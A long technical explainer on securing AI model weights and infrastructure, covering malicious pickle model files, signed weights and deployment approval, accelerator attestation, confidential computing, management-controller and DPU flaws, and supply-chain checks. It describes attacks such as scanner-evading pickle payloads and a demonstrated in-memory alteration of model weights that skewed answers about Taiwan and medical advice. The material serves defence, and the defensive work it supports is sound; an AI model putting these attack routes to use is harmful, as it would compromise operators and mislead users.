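Some model files can run harmful code on a server as soon as they are opened. The most common type uses pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects and the basis for the PyTorch toolkit's default format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to almost any Python function, so opening the file runs whatever code its author put in it.

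Attackers have exploited this on Hugging Face. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) reports that in early 2024 researchers found more than a hundred models there that could run code when loaded. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious models that stole passwords or gave the attacker remote control of the machine. It also found that about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories still contained pickle files.

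Two common defenses are scanners and restricted loaders. Scanners search a file for function calls known to be dangerous, but attackers can use calls the scanner doesn't list or reach forbidden ones indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since late 2024, allows only a short list of approved functions. This is safer, but in a sample of 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle files, 15% had at least one model that the loader could not load. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep their models working.

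PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, works out a separate list of permitted functions for each software library. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded about 80% of the 252 harmless ones. An operator would still have to deal with the harmless models it did not load.

For production, it is better to ban pickle and use a format such as SafeTensors, which stores only the weight values. Converting an old file usually requires opening it, so operators should do this on an isolated machine with no access to passwords or other models. They also have to check the signature before opening the file, because a later check can't undo any code the file has already run.

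### What a valid signature does not show

If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will sign a poisoned model and every later check will pass. The same is true if a faulty chip corrupted the weights during training. A signature also does not show that a model is accurate or behaves well. A developer can add test results to the signed information, but a customer then knows only that the developer vouches for them.

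The signer may also have been compromised. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack, in which customers installed malicious software updates that carried the company's genuine signature. Google acknowledges that its guarantee assumes the training system is trustworthy. Outsiders can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result. Few could afford to repeat a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, and even then, small differences in the order of the hardware's calculations could produce different weights.

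Signatures help an operator investigate strange behavior. If a model's answers have changed but its files still match the signed manifest, the operator can look for the cause in the software, the hardware or the requests. Signatures do not protect against theft, since a stolen copy of Larch would still pass the check.

### Approving the right model for production

A signature check can confirm that a model file is authentic, but not that it is the version the operator meant to deploy. Larch's developer might sign hundreds of checkpoints, including some from before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. If an engineer deployed one of those early checkpoints by mistake, it would pass every signature check. Guo and Tomlinson warn about such accidental deployments and recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into production.

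The approval should name the digest of the manifest, because a name such as "larch-latest" can later point to a different model. The people responsible for releases can sign a short statement giving the digest, the permitted environment and an expiry date. Production servers would then require both the developer's signature and a current approval. This also stops an intruder from restoring an old version that has a known flaw but whose developer's signature is still valid.

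Approvals become more complicated when someone modifies a model after testing it. Compressing Larch to four bits or merging an adapter into it changes the digests, so the original signature no longer applies. Ayushi and Sharma list both among the cases that are still difficult. The conversion software can sign a new statement that links the digest of the original to the digest of the result. Anyone relying on that statement has to trust the conversion software, or repeat the conversion and compare the files. The operator should also repeat the important tests on the compressed version, because compression can change how a model behaves.

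People can't judge a model from a 64-character digest, so the approval screen should show the catalogue entry, the test results for those exact files, and what differs from the version now in use. Even so, someone who approves twenty routine updates a week may stop reading them carefully. Operators can reduce this risk by reserving human approval for new models and new environments, and letting software approve restarts of versions that people have already approved. They should also keep the previous version's approval current, so that staff can go back to it quickly if the new model fails overnight.

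## How does an accelerator prove its identity and its firmware?

Even a correct check of Larch's files does not cover the accelerators that the server then loads the weights into. An accelerator could be running firmware with a known flaw, or a program could be imitating an accelerator. In attestation, the accelerator signs a report of its identity and firmware, and another party checks the report. This can detect both problems without relying on the server's operating system, which an intruder may control.

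NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, has published only part of its design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the rest for the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. The researchers intercepted messages between the chip and its driver (the software that controls it) and compared them with NVIDIA's patents and open-source code.

### A key that depends on the firmware

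During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses in each H100. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which identifies that chip as genuine.

At power-on, the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. It also measures the firmware, which means computing its digest, and combines certain measurements with the fused secret to derive a second private key, the attestation key. In simplified form:

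attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware digest)

F always produces the same key from the same inputs, but it is a one-way function, so nobody can work backward from the key to the secret. Changing a single bit of the measured firmware produces an unrelated key. The chip's permanent identity key signs a certificate that records the attestation key and the firmware it belongs to.

Suppose a chip runs firmware version 11, which has a flaw that lets an intruder steal the attestation key. The operator then installs version 12, and the chip derives a new key. The intruder can still sign reports with the stolen key, but that key's certificate ties it to version 11. This protection fails if the intruder can also get the fused secret.

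### From random number to ready state

Gu and colleagues describe a procedure that goes roughly as follows.

1. The driver runs in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. It opens an encrypted session with the accelerator.
2. The verifier, the program that judges the evidence, collects a chain of five certificates and checks each one.
3. The verifier sends the accelerator a fresh random number.
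4. The accelerator returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, most simply thought of as digests of firmware components and settings, along with details that identify the firmware and driver versions.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with reference values, the approved digests for those versions.
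6. If everything matches, software in the virtual machine can mark the accelerator as ready, and it begins to accept computing jobs.

The first of the five certificates covers the attestation key, and the second covers the chip's permanent identity. The three above them cover the NVIDIA authority that provisioned the chip, the chip model, and NVIDIA's root key. The chip supplies the first two and the driver supplies the other three. Since an intruder may have altered the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

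NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 results and descriptive details that the company's current software can return for each accelerator. The most important checks guard against different kinds of deception.

| Check | What it rules out | What could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain ends at the verifier's copy of NVIDIA's root | Counterfeit or simulated accelerators | A program that invents its own keys and signs its own report |
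| Revocation status | Chips and keys that NVIDIA no longer trusts | A chip whose secret an attacker has extracted |
| Signature on the report | Changes made after the chip signed it | A report in which an intruder has replaced a bad digest with a good one |
| Random number | Old reports | A recording from last month, before someone changed the firmware |
| Firmware identity in the certificate matches the report | An attestation key from different firmware | A report about version 12 signed with a key stolen from version 11 |
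| Signature on the reference values | Forged lists of approved digests | An intruder's list that includes the intruder's firmware |
| Measurements match the reference values | Unexpected firmware or settings | A genuine chip in the wrong state |
| Debugging is off and secure boot is on | Chips open to inspection or unsigned firmware | A genuine chip with a debugging route into the workload |

The revocation check needs its own random number, because otherwise an intruder could replay an answer from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate. If NVIDIA has only placed a certificate on hold, its software produces a warning, so the operator should decide in advance whether a warning keeps a machine out of service.

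These checks do not show that the accelerator is in the right server. An intruder could forward the random number to a genuine chip elsewhere and return its report. The report would carry the other chip's identity, so an operator who records which chip belongs in which slot can catch this. The record does not help if the intruder has moved the expected chip to another machine.

In the last step of the procedure, according to Gu and colleagues, the user chooses whether to mark the accelerator as ready after a successful check. Careless or malicious software in the virtual machine might mark it as ready without waiting for the result. A model owner should therefore enforce the result elsewhere, most naturally by withholding the key to the weights until the accelerator passes the verifier's check.

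NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically happening once, at startup. This avoids delaying users' requests, but the operator of a server that runs for months may then rely on a single attestation report for all that time. The operator should repeat attestation after every reset, repair or firmware update, and on a schedule in between.

### Where the approved digests come from

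The reference values come from the company that wrote the firmware. NVIDIA generates a signed file of expected measurements, called a reference integrity manifest, for each release of its driver and each release of its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the accelerator's board. The measurements cover firmware, fixed hardware settings, the state of the hardware after startup and some settings that change while it runs. A verifier needs both the driver file and the VBIOS file, because NVIDIA releases them separately.

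NVIDIA's verification software finds these files by version. For example, NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows a request for the file belonging to driver 535.104.05. If an accelerator runs an old version, the verifier fetches the old file and the measurements match, so the accelerator can pass even if its firmware has a serious, well-known flaw.

NVIDIA can prevent this by revoking the certificate that signed the old file, and its *Architecture Overview* describes a service for checking whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. An operator may want to reject a version sooner than NVIDIA does, or one that NVIDIA still considers acceptable, so it should also keep its own list of permitted versions and compare each report with that list.

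A match also shows only that the firmware is what NVIDIA released. The operator can't inspect most of it for flaws, because NVIDIA keeps the source code closed. Even the meaning of the measurements can be obscure. One developer, after reading the source code of NVIDIA's verification software, still had to ask on the company's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

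### NVIDIA's verifier or the operator's own

The simplest option is to have NVIDIA check the evidence. Its cloud service receives a report, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed result that other software can verify. But the operator needs a connection to NVIDIA whenever it attests a machine. NVIDIA also collects the operator's IP addresses and the unique identity of each accelerator, which could reveal a lot about the size of a secret cluster.

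An operator can instead run NVIDIA's local verifier, which compares the values on the operator's own machine. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* recommends local verification for isolated networks and promises "zero network dependencies after initial setup". That seems overstated, because *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that still uses NVIDIA's cloud services for reference values and revocation status. NVIDIA also discourages running the verifier by itself in production and recommends using it through a larger software kit.

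Trust Outpost, a version that runs entirely on the operator's premises, is a better fit for a site with no outside connection. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that Trust Outpost keeps local copies of the reference values and revocation data, and that customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. Those copies go out of date. If the operator refreshes them on the first of each month and NVIDIA revokes a chip on the second, the site could keep accepting that chip for about four weeks.

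Running a verifier gives the operator more control over privacy, outages and policy, but the firmware check still depends on NVIDIA, which issues the certificates and the reference values. The operator's verifier also does little for the hospital in the earlier example, which would still have to trust the operator's report of the results. The hospital should choose the random number itself and either run the verifier or use one that it trusts.

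The server's main processor needs checking too, because the protected virtual machine runs there. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the accelerator. The hospital would require both checks to pass before it sent any patient records.

Operators should plan for outages in the services that verification relies on. Servers in a large cluster restart constantly, and none can rejoin during an outage if the operator requires a live answer. One reasonable compromise is to accept a stored revocation answer for up to a day. The operator should never skip checking the signature, the random number or the measurements, since this requires no connection once the reference files are on site. Operators also should not build a production system on the free version of NVIDIA's services, which NVIDIA (2025) offers for research and development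 "AS-IS", without its usual business support.

### What Hopper and Blackwell protect

A valid attestation report can show that an accelerator is in its confidential-computing mode. That mode protects different things on Hopper accelerators than on the newer Blackwell generation.

In both, the accelerator works with a main processor from AMD or Intel that isolates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory. Data travels between the processor and the accelerator over a link called PCIe. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The accelerator fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Accelerators in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster link.

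*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's modes. The last column of the table below also draws on Gu and colleagues.

| Mode | PCIe link | NVLink | Accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one accelerator | Encrypted | Not used | Isolated from the host, but not encrypted |
| Hopper, eight accelerators | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Isolated from the host, but not encrypted |
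| Blackwell, up to eight accelerators | Encrypted | Encrypted | Isolated from the host; data decrypted on entry |

Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in readable form in the accelerator's memory while it works on them. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise describe the accelerator decrypting data as it enters protected memory and then processing it, though one passage mentions keys for encrypting "GPU memories." Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write instead that weights stay encrypted the entire time they are in accelerator memory. That claim is mistaken, or at least unsupported by NVIDIA's documents.

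The chip relies on a barrier, rather than encryption, to keep the host out of the protected region. Gu and colleagues tested a related barrier around the H100's registers, the small storage locations that control the chip and report its status. They tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the address range open to the host. About 8% returned a nonzero value with confidential mode off, compared with 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented all of the registers that remain accessible, and Gu and colleagues want it to explain why they need to be.

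According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode also limits administrators' access by disabling a common hardware debugging connection and restricting the management controller to basic information about the accelerator's health. A separate development mode leaves the encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, which could reveal something about the workload. A verifier should reject that mode in production.

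The memory sits inside the same package as the chip, so reading it directly would require opening the package without destroying it. NVIDIA says the mode is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks. NVLink on an eight-accelerator Hopper server is more exposed because the traffic leaves the package and passes through separate switches. NVIDIA removed encryption from that link to improve performance, though it added the switches to the attestation. An operator worried about tampering with the server itself should prefer Blackwell for models that need several accelerators.

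Blackwell can also in principle encrypt the PCIe link in hardware and avoid bounce buffers, if the main processor, firmware and driver all support it. In tests that Asad and Grunseid published in June 2026, a Blackwell server still used bounce buffers. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the next generation, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack.

Thiergart and colleagues consider even Blackwell insufficient for their highest security level. Its memory isolation and code verification depend on the protected environment in the main processor, so a flaw there can also expose the accelerator. They want accelerators that can block the host's access on their own and that verify one another's identities before exchanging data directly, without going through the host.

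### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD (2025) lists similar features for its MI350 series, including secure boot and attestation based on an industry method called DICE. Like the H100, a chip that uses DICE derives keys from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. For confidential computing, AMD suggests pairing the MI350P with AMD server processors. According to AMD, its SEV-TIO processor technology lets a protected virtual machine retrieve a device's identity and settings before trusting it.

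AMD (2026) announced secure boot and encrypted links between accelerators for its newer MI400 series, but the announcement does not explain how a customer would verify a chip. A buyer should ask AMD for the equivalent of NVIDIA's list of checks, and for a demonstration in which the verifier rejects an accelerator with the wrong firmware.

Google has a working system for its own TPUs, but outsiders have less to check. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on users' private data. From the Trillium generation onward, its TPU servers have a hardware root of trust based on Titan, Google's security chip. Servers attest to one another before they connect, and Google gives a server its credentials only if its measurements match reference values Google keeps internally. A server that fails cannot connect to the others.

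Google has published digests of the service's software and had an outside firm audit the design. As of November 2025, it planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. Until it does, users have to trust Google and the auditor that the servers apply the right checks. Google designed this system for its own service, so a company renting TPUs may not get the same protection.

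Amazon emphasizes isolation from its own staff. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that its employees have no mechanism to reach customers' data on its Nitro servers, including those with Trainium accelerators. AWS also offers NitroTPM, which lets customers attest the virtual machine they rent (an "instance"). This provides useful evidence about the software on the machine, but the accelerator doesn't sign it. It is unclear whether Trainium produces a signed report of its own for customers.

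NVIDIA's arrangement is the easiest of the four for an outsider to examine, even though much of its firmware is closed. A customer can get the signed evidence and the reference values and repeat the comparison.

### Standards that could work across makers

An operator with accelerators from several makers may need a different verification program for each. Open standards cover parts of the problem.

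The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by the industry group DMTF, defines the messages that one component uses to request another's certificates and signed measurements. It also lets the two agree on keys for an encrypted session. On the H100, the driver sends the requests and a processor on the chip answers them. Network cards, storage drives and other kinds of hardware can use the same messages. SPDM does not determine which firmware is acceptable, so the operator still needs reference values and a policy.

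Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022. Anyone can examine its circuit design and firmware for flaws, which is useful because everything else relies on this component. But inspecting the public design can't confirm that a factory built a particular chip correctly, and the rest of the chip's firmware may remain closed.

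The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has defined the roles in attestation. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. The verifier relies on an endorser, which vouches for the device, and a reference value provider, which supplies the approved digests. For Larch, the attester is the server with its accelerators, and the relying party is the model's developer, who decides whether to release the weights. NVIDIA is the endorser and the reference value provider, and also the verifier if the developer uses NVIDIA's cloud service.

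The IETF also distinguishes two ways of passing the evidence. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, say that Intel's verification service supports both. The passport model is convenient when a server deals with many relying parties, since it can show them all the same result. The result should expire quickly, though, because the firmware could change after the check.

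A common file format for reference values would help too. The IETF is developing one called CoRIM, and NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses a draft of it for network equipment. According to an IETF wiki page, NVIDIA's public service can supply reference values in CoRIM or an older format.

### One outdated accelerator out of eight

Suppose server 214 has eight Hopper accelerators and restarts after a repair. The operator has approved only VBIOS version 12, because version 11 has a security flaw. The verifier sends each accelerator a different random number and gets eight properly signed reports. Seven contain the digest for version 12, but the report from accelerator 6 contains the digest for version 11.

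NVIDIA has not revoked its reference file for version 11, so all eight accelerators pass the standard comparison. Accelerator 6 fails only the check against the operator's own list of permitted versions. The verifier records the failure and sends the result to the software that assigns jobs.

When one accelerator is in doubt, the operator quarantines the whole server by taking it out of service, and the server does not receive the key to Larch's weights. In Hopper's eight-accelerator mode, all eight belong to one virtual machine and exchange unencrypted data, so the seven good accelerators would share their data with the doubtful one. If 1% of accelerators had outdated firmware, scattered at random, about 7.7% of eight-accelerator servers would contain at least one and have to be quarantined.

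**Finding the cause.** Before changing anything, the operator saves the reports and compares accelerator 6's identity with the hardware records. The records show that a technician installed it that morning to replace a broken one, and that it had been in storage since before version 12 came out, which is an innocent explanation for the older firmware. If the same chip had reported version 12 the week before, someone might have deliberately installed the older version to exploit its flaw. The operator would then have searched other servers for the same change and treated server 214 as evidence, since updating it immediately could have erased traces of the intruder.

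**Update.** An administrator installs firmware version 12 on accelerator 6 and restarts the server. The chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. The accelerator stays in quarantine even if the update software reports a successful installation, because that report doesn't come from the chip.

**Renewed attestation.** The verifier sends new random numbers to all eight accelerators and also checks the switches between them. The seven earlier passes no longer count because the server has since restarted. Accelerator 6 now reports the digest for version 12. If the update changed firmware used to derive the attestation key, the chip also has a new key and certificate, so the operator should recognize it by its permanent identity.

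**Return to service.** All eight accelerators pass both NVIDIA's comparison and the operator's list. The operator runs a short test job with no sensitive data, then allows the server to receive the key to Larch's weights and rejoin the cluster. It files both sets of reports with the repair record and starts attesting spare accelerators before technicians install them.

The same policy could cause a much larger outage when version 13 is released. If the operator replaced 12 with 13 on its list overnight, every server that had not yet been updated would fail its next attestation. The operator should permit both versions for a fixed period, update the servers in batches and then remove version 12. If version 12 has a serious flaw, the operator has to shorten that period and accept that some servers will be idle until they are updated.

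## How are servers and network equipment checked from delivery to disposal?

Besides accelerators, Server 214 contains main processors, drives, network cards, a management controller and many smaller parts, some with their own firmware. Eclypsium, a company that sells security checks for this hardware, counts dozens of components and thousands of program files in each server. An attacker could alter one of them before delivery or while the server is in use, and could recover data from the drives after the operator discards them.

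### Before anyone switches the server on

Suppose server 214 arrives in a delivery of 1,250 servers holding 10,000 accelerators. For each one, the operator needs a chain of custody, a record of who held the equipment at each stage between the factory and the loading dock. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) document that described staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing surveillance implants and sending it on. Numbered seals, photographs of the packaging and a log of every stop make this harder to do unnoticed. But a state agency can probably copy a seal, so an unbroken seal is weak evidence by itself that nobody tampered with the equipment.

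The operator then compares the server with its parts list. Some makers supply a platform certificate, a signed list of the components installed at the factory and their serial numbers. Software reads the serial numbers of the installed parts and reports any differences. This catches a swapped drive or network card, but not an added chip that never identifies itself or a substitute that reports a copied serial number.

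Counterfeits are a more ordinary problem. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Fake network equipment has a longer history. In May 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco devices, a business that took in more than $100 million. Many were older or used devices altered to look like new, more expensive ones, and some ended up in military systems.

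A counterfeit accelerator is fairly easy to catch because it can't produce a certificate chain that ends at the maker's root. Power supplies, cables and memory modules usually have no such certificates, so the operator depends mainly on buying from trusted sources. For the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues recommend lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. They also recommend inspecting critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. Suppliers would have to pass the same security terms on to their subcontractors.

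The draft would have operators write features such as attestation and memory isolation into their purchase contracts, along with the right to test accelerators before accepting them. But nobody can add a root of trust to a finished chip, so buyers have to ask for it while the maker is still designing the hardware, years before delivery. Probably only the largest customers have enough influence to get it included.

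### What 300 tests reveal about 10,000 accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues propose that the operator test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. A tester tries to read an accelerator's protected memory from the host, which should fail. The tester also requests an attestation report and checks that it is valid, then tries to load unsigned firmware, which the accelerator should reject.

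Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accelerators delivered (1%) are bad, and the operator tests 300 chosen at random. Each bad device has a 97% chance of not being tested. The chance that all 100 go untested is about 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so the operator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is much lower when fewer devices are bad.

| Bad devices among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
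|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

If all 300 pass, the operator can be fairly confident that less than about 1% of the delivery is bad, but that could still mean dozens of bad devices. If only one device were bad, the operator would have to test 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

These figures assume that the tests always detect a bad device. If they detect only half of the bad devices, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 falls from 95% to 78%. The operator also has to choose the sample after delivery, because a supplier who knows which crates the operator will open can keep bad devices out of them.

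Sampling works well for problems that many devices share, such as a design mistake, the wrong firmware version or a pallet of counterfeits. It is also the only practical choice for tests that take hours or destroy the device. But it is nearly useless against an attacker who alters one accelerator out of 10,000. Attestation is quick and does no damage, so the operator should run it on every accelerator and use sampling only for the slower tests.

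Neither method reliably finds a backdoor built into the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism. They want chip makers to protect their own design and production, and operators to buy critical parts from several suppliers where they can. Operators have a limited choice of accelerator suppliers.

### Small computers with power over the server

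Once server 214 is in service, several components can control it, or the data passing through it, without the operating system's knowledge.

| Component | Its job | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Lets administrators control power, startup and firmware remotely | Install altered firmware, or start the server from other software |
| Boot firmware, usually a type called UEFI | Prepares the hardware and loads the operating system | Run hidden code before any security software starts |
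| Smart network card, or data processing unit (DPU) | Handles networking, encryption and storage for the server | Read traffic and, with some settings, read or change the server's memory |
| Network switch | Carries traffic and keeps networks apart | Copy traffic elsewhere, or join networks that should be separate |

Security researchers worry most about management controllers, because these work even when the server is off and one management system may reach thousands of them. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of controllers that data centers use and turned them into nine working exploits.

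Operators often buy smart network cards to make servers safer. A card that runs its own operating system, known as a data processing unit (DPU), can filter traffic and hold encryption keys where an intruder on the server can't reach them. But in *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov presented a way around secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card. Lyakhov used it to build the first known DPU bootkit, which is malicious code that loads before the card's operating system, and could then attack the server's memory from the card.

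### A management controller flaw that attackers used

The best-documented recent case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, the management controller software on which many server makers build their own products. The flaw let an attacker skip the login and take full control of the management controller, and with it the server. AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10. It affected HPE's Cray XD670, a server for eight AI accelerators, among other machines.

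AMI released a fix on March 11, 2025, and Eclypsium, which had found the flaw, described it publicly a week later. On June 25, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first flaw in a management controller on the list. CISA gave federal agencies until July 16 to deal with it. The agency did not say who the attackers were or what they had done.

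The fix was slow to reach servers because AMI sent it to the server makers, each of which had to build it into its own firmware, test it and publish an update. Operators then had to take every affected server out of use to install the update. An operator that finished within three months would have patched its servers before CISA issued its warning, but possibly not before attackers began exploiting the flaw.

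Keeping the controllers on a separate network would have helped a great deal. But even if that network was perfectly isolated, an attacker who had broken into a server's operating system could still reach the flaw through the internal link between the server and its controller.

### Keeping the approved firmware and settings

The simplest protection is for each device to accept only firmware that its maker has signed. Old versions with known flaws are signed too, so the device should also refuse to install any version below a minimum that the operator sets. This occasionally causes trouble when a new version is unstable and the operator can't return to the old one. Testing each update on a few servers for a week or two first reduces that risk.

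Each time a server starts, secure boot checks that its startup code is signed with a key on the server's list of accepted keys, so the protection depends on which keys are on that list. In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one of these keys had leaked, so anyone who had it could sign startup code that the affected machines would accept. Those machines could still correctly show secure boot as enabled. During acceptance, an operator should therefore check the list of keys and remove any it doesn't need.

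The management network should have no route from the internet or from the network that customers' jobs use. Administrators can enter through one closely monitored machine that requires individual logins. The controllers don't need to communicate with each other, so the switches should block traffic between them. An intruder who takes over the controller in server 214 then can't move directly to the one in server 215. An outage of the entry machine can lock administrators out when they most need access, so the operator needs a second, equally guarded way in.

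Many attacks on firmware rely on a setting that was left unsafe. One such setting controls the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of a server's memory each attached device can reach. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports on attacks through graphics cards that work only when the IOMMU is disabled, which is the default in BIOS settings. An operator that never changes the default may therefore be vulnerable.

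A configuration baseline is the operator's list of approved settings for each type of machine. For server 214, it might cover the IOMMU, secure boot keys, debugging ports, the accounts on the management controller and the network card's access to memory. The baseline for a switch would specify which ports may communicate and whether any of them copies traffic elsewhere.

Settings change over time, often for innocent reasons. A technician may turn off a protection to diagnose a fault and forget to turn it back on, or a firmware update may restore the factory defaults. Software should therefore compare every machine with its baseline at least once a day and after every repair. With 200 settings on each of 1,250 servers, it would compare 250,000 values. If one in 10,000 differed, staff would have a manageable 25 differences to explain, but at one in 100 they would have 2,500 and would soon start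 ignoring them.

An intruder who controls a management controller can make it report whatever settings the operator expects to see. Signed measurements from a root of trust are harder to fake. Where a device can't provide them, the operator can at least read the same setting in two ways, for example through the controller and the operating system, and compare the results.

### A model altered in memory

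In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker could tamper with a running model from one of these components. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) names NVIDIA as Eclypsium's partner in the work. The researchers altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), an altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. The attack took less than a minute, and users would not have noticed it.

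*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the research, reports that the attacker must already control the smart network card or the management controller, and that certain protective settings must be off. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Eclypsium replied that protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. Both are probably right, since the defaults are often unsafe.

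Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells checks on management controllers, servers and accelerators. It also joined NVIDIA's program for startups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). But two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often a real attacker would find a data center in the state the attack requires.

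Checking the model's signature would not have revealed the change. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as saying that a privileged component can alter a model after normal verification has finished. The files on disk and the record of the check remain correct.

A daily comparison with the configuration baseline would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, because it would have found the disabled protections before anyone exploited them. Attestation of the network card and the management controller would have detected altered firmware, but not an intruder who used a stolen password on a device with genuine firmware. The operator should therefore also watch for unexpected administrator logins.

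The operator could also compute digests of the weights in memory from time to time. This detects tampering only if the checking program runs somewhere the intruder can't reach, and runs while the altered weights are still in memory. Asking the model a fixed set of questions every hour is easier, but mainly catches crude damage. If the attacker changed only the answers about Taiwan, a test set about medicine and arithmetic would miss the change. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could also lead a model to choose unsafe software components when it writes code, but few operators would have a test for that.

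Confidential computing could block the attack by preventing devices outside the protected virtual machine from accessing its memory. But according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, this does not protect against a compromised administrator of the system that checks attestation and releases keys.

### When one customer leaves and another arrives

A cloud company may rent the same server to a drug company in March and to a bank in April. The drug company's data could remain in the accelerators' memory, on the local disks or in a saved crash report. The drug company could also have deliberately left something behind, such as firmware altered to spy on the bank.

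According to slides from a talk at SoCal Linux Expo (2026), accelerators often do not clear their local memory between programs, and each query to a language model can leak 181 MB. That figure matches a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits published in January 2024. Trail of Bits measured the leak on one AMD graphics card, and the flaw did not affect the NVIDIA chips it tested. Still, the slides recommend that the driver fill memory with zeros before another program can use it, which takes little time on any accelerator. One that can write several terabytes per second clears 192 GB in less than a tenth of a second.

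Firmware takes more effort to clean. In 2019, Eclypsium researchers rented an entire server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the management controller's firmware and added a user account. When they returned the server and rented it again, IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the altered firmware. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware on every controller between customers, even if the controller reported up-to-date firmware. It also began erasing the logs and changing the passwords.

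When a customer leaves an AI server, it makes sense for the operator to destroy the encryption keys for the local disks, clear the memory, reinstall or verify all firmware, restore the configuration baseline and attest the server again. Eclypsium's *Securing AI Data Centers* lists validating firmware between tasks as one of the difficulties of cleaning shared machines.

How often to run the full process depends mostly on how much working time the server loses to it. If the process takes 20 minutes and a customer stays for a month, the server loses about 0.05% of its working time. If customers change every hour, it loses 25%. A sensible compromise is to clear memory after every job and run the full process when the server passes to another customer. Customers with short jobs can share a pool of servers where they run only inside virtual machines and so never control the firmware.

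### Sound firmware on a chip that miscalculates

An accelerator can pass attestation and still produce wrong results. In silent data corruption, a manufacturing defect or wear in the chip causes an occasional wrong calculation, with no error message. Attestation doesn't detect the fault because the firmware is still what the maker released and its digest matches.

These faults are rare in any one chip but common in a large cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 NVIDIA accelerators. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed six of the stops to silent data corruption, counting only the cases it noticed. In *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025), the company put the rate of such faults at roughly one device in a thousand. In its 2023 report on its first Gemini models, Google said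 it expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

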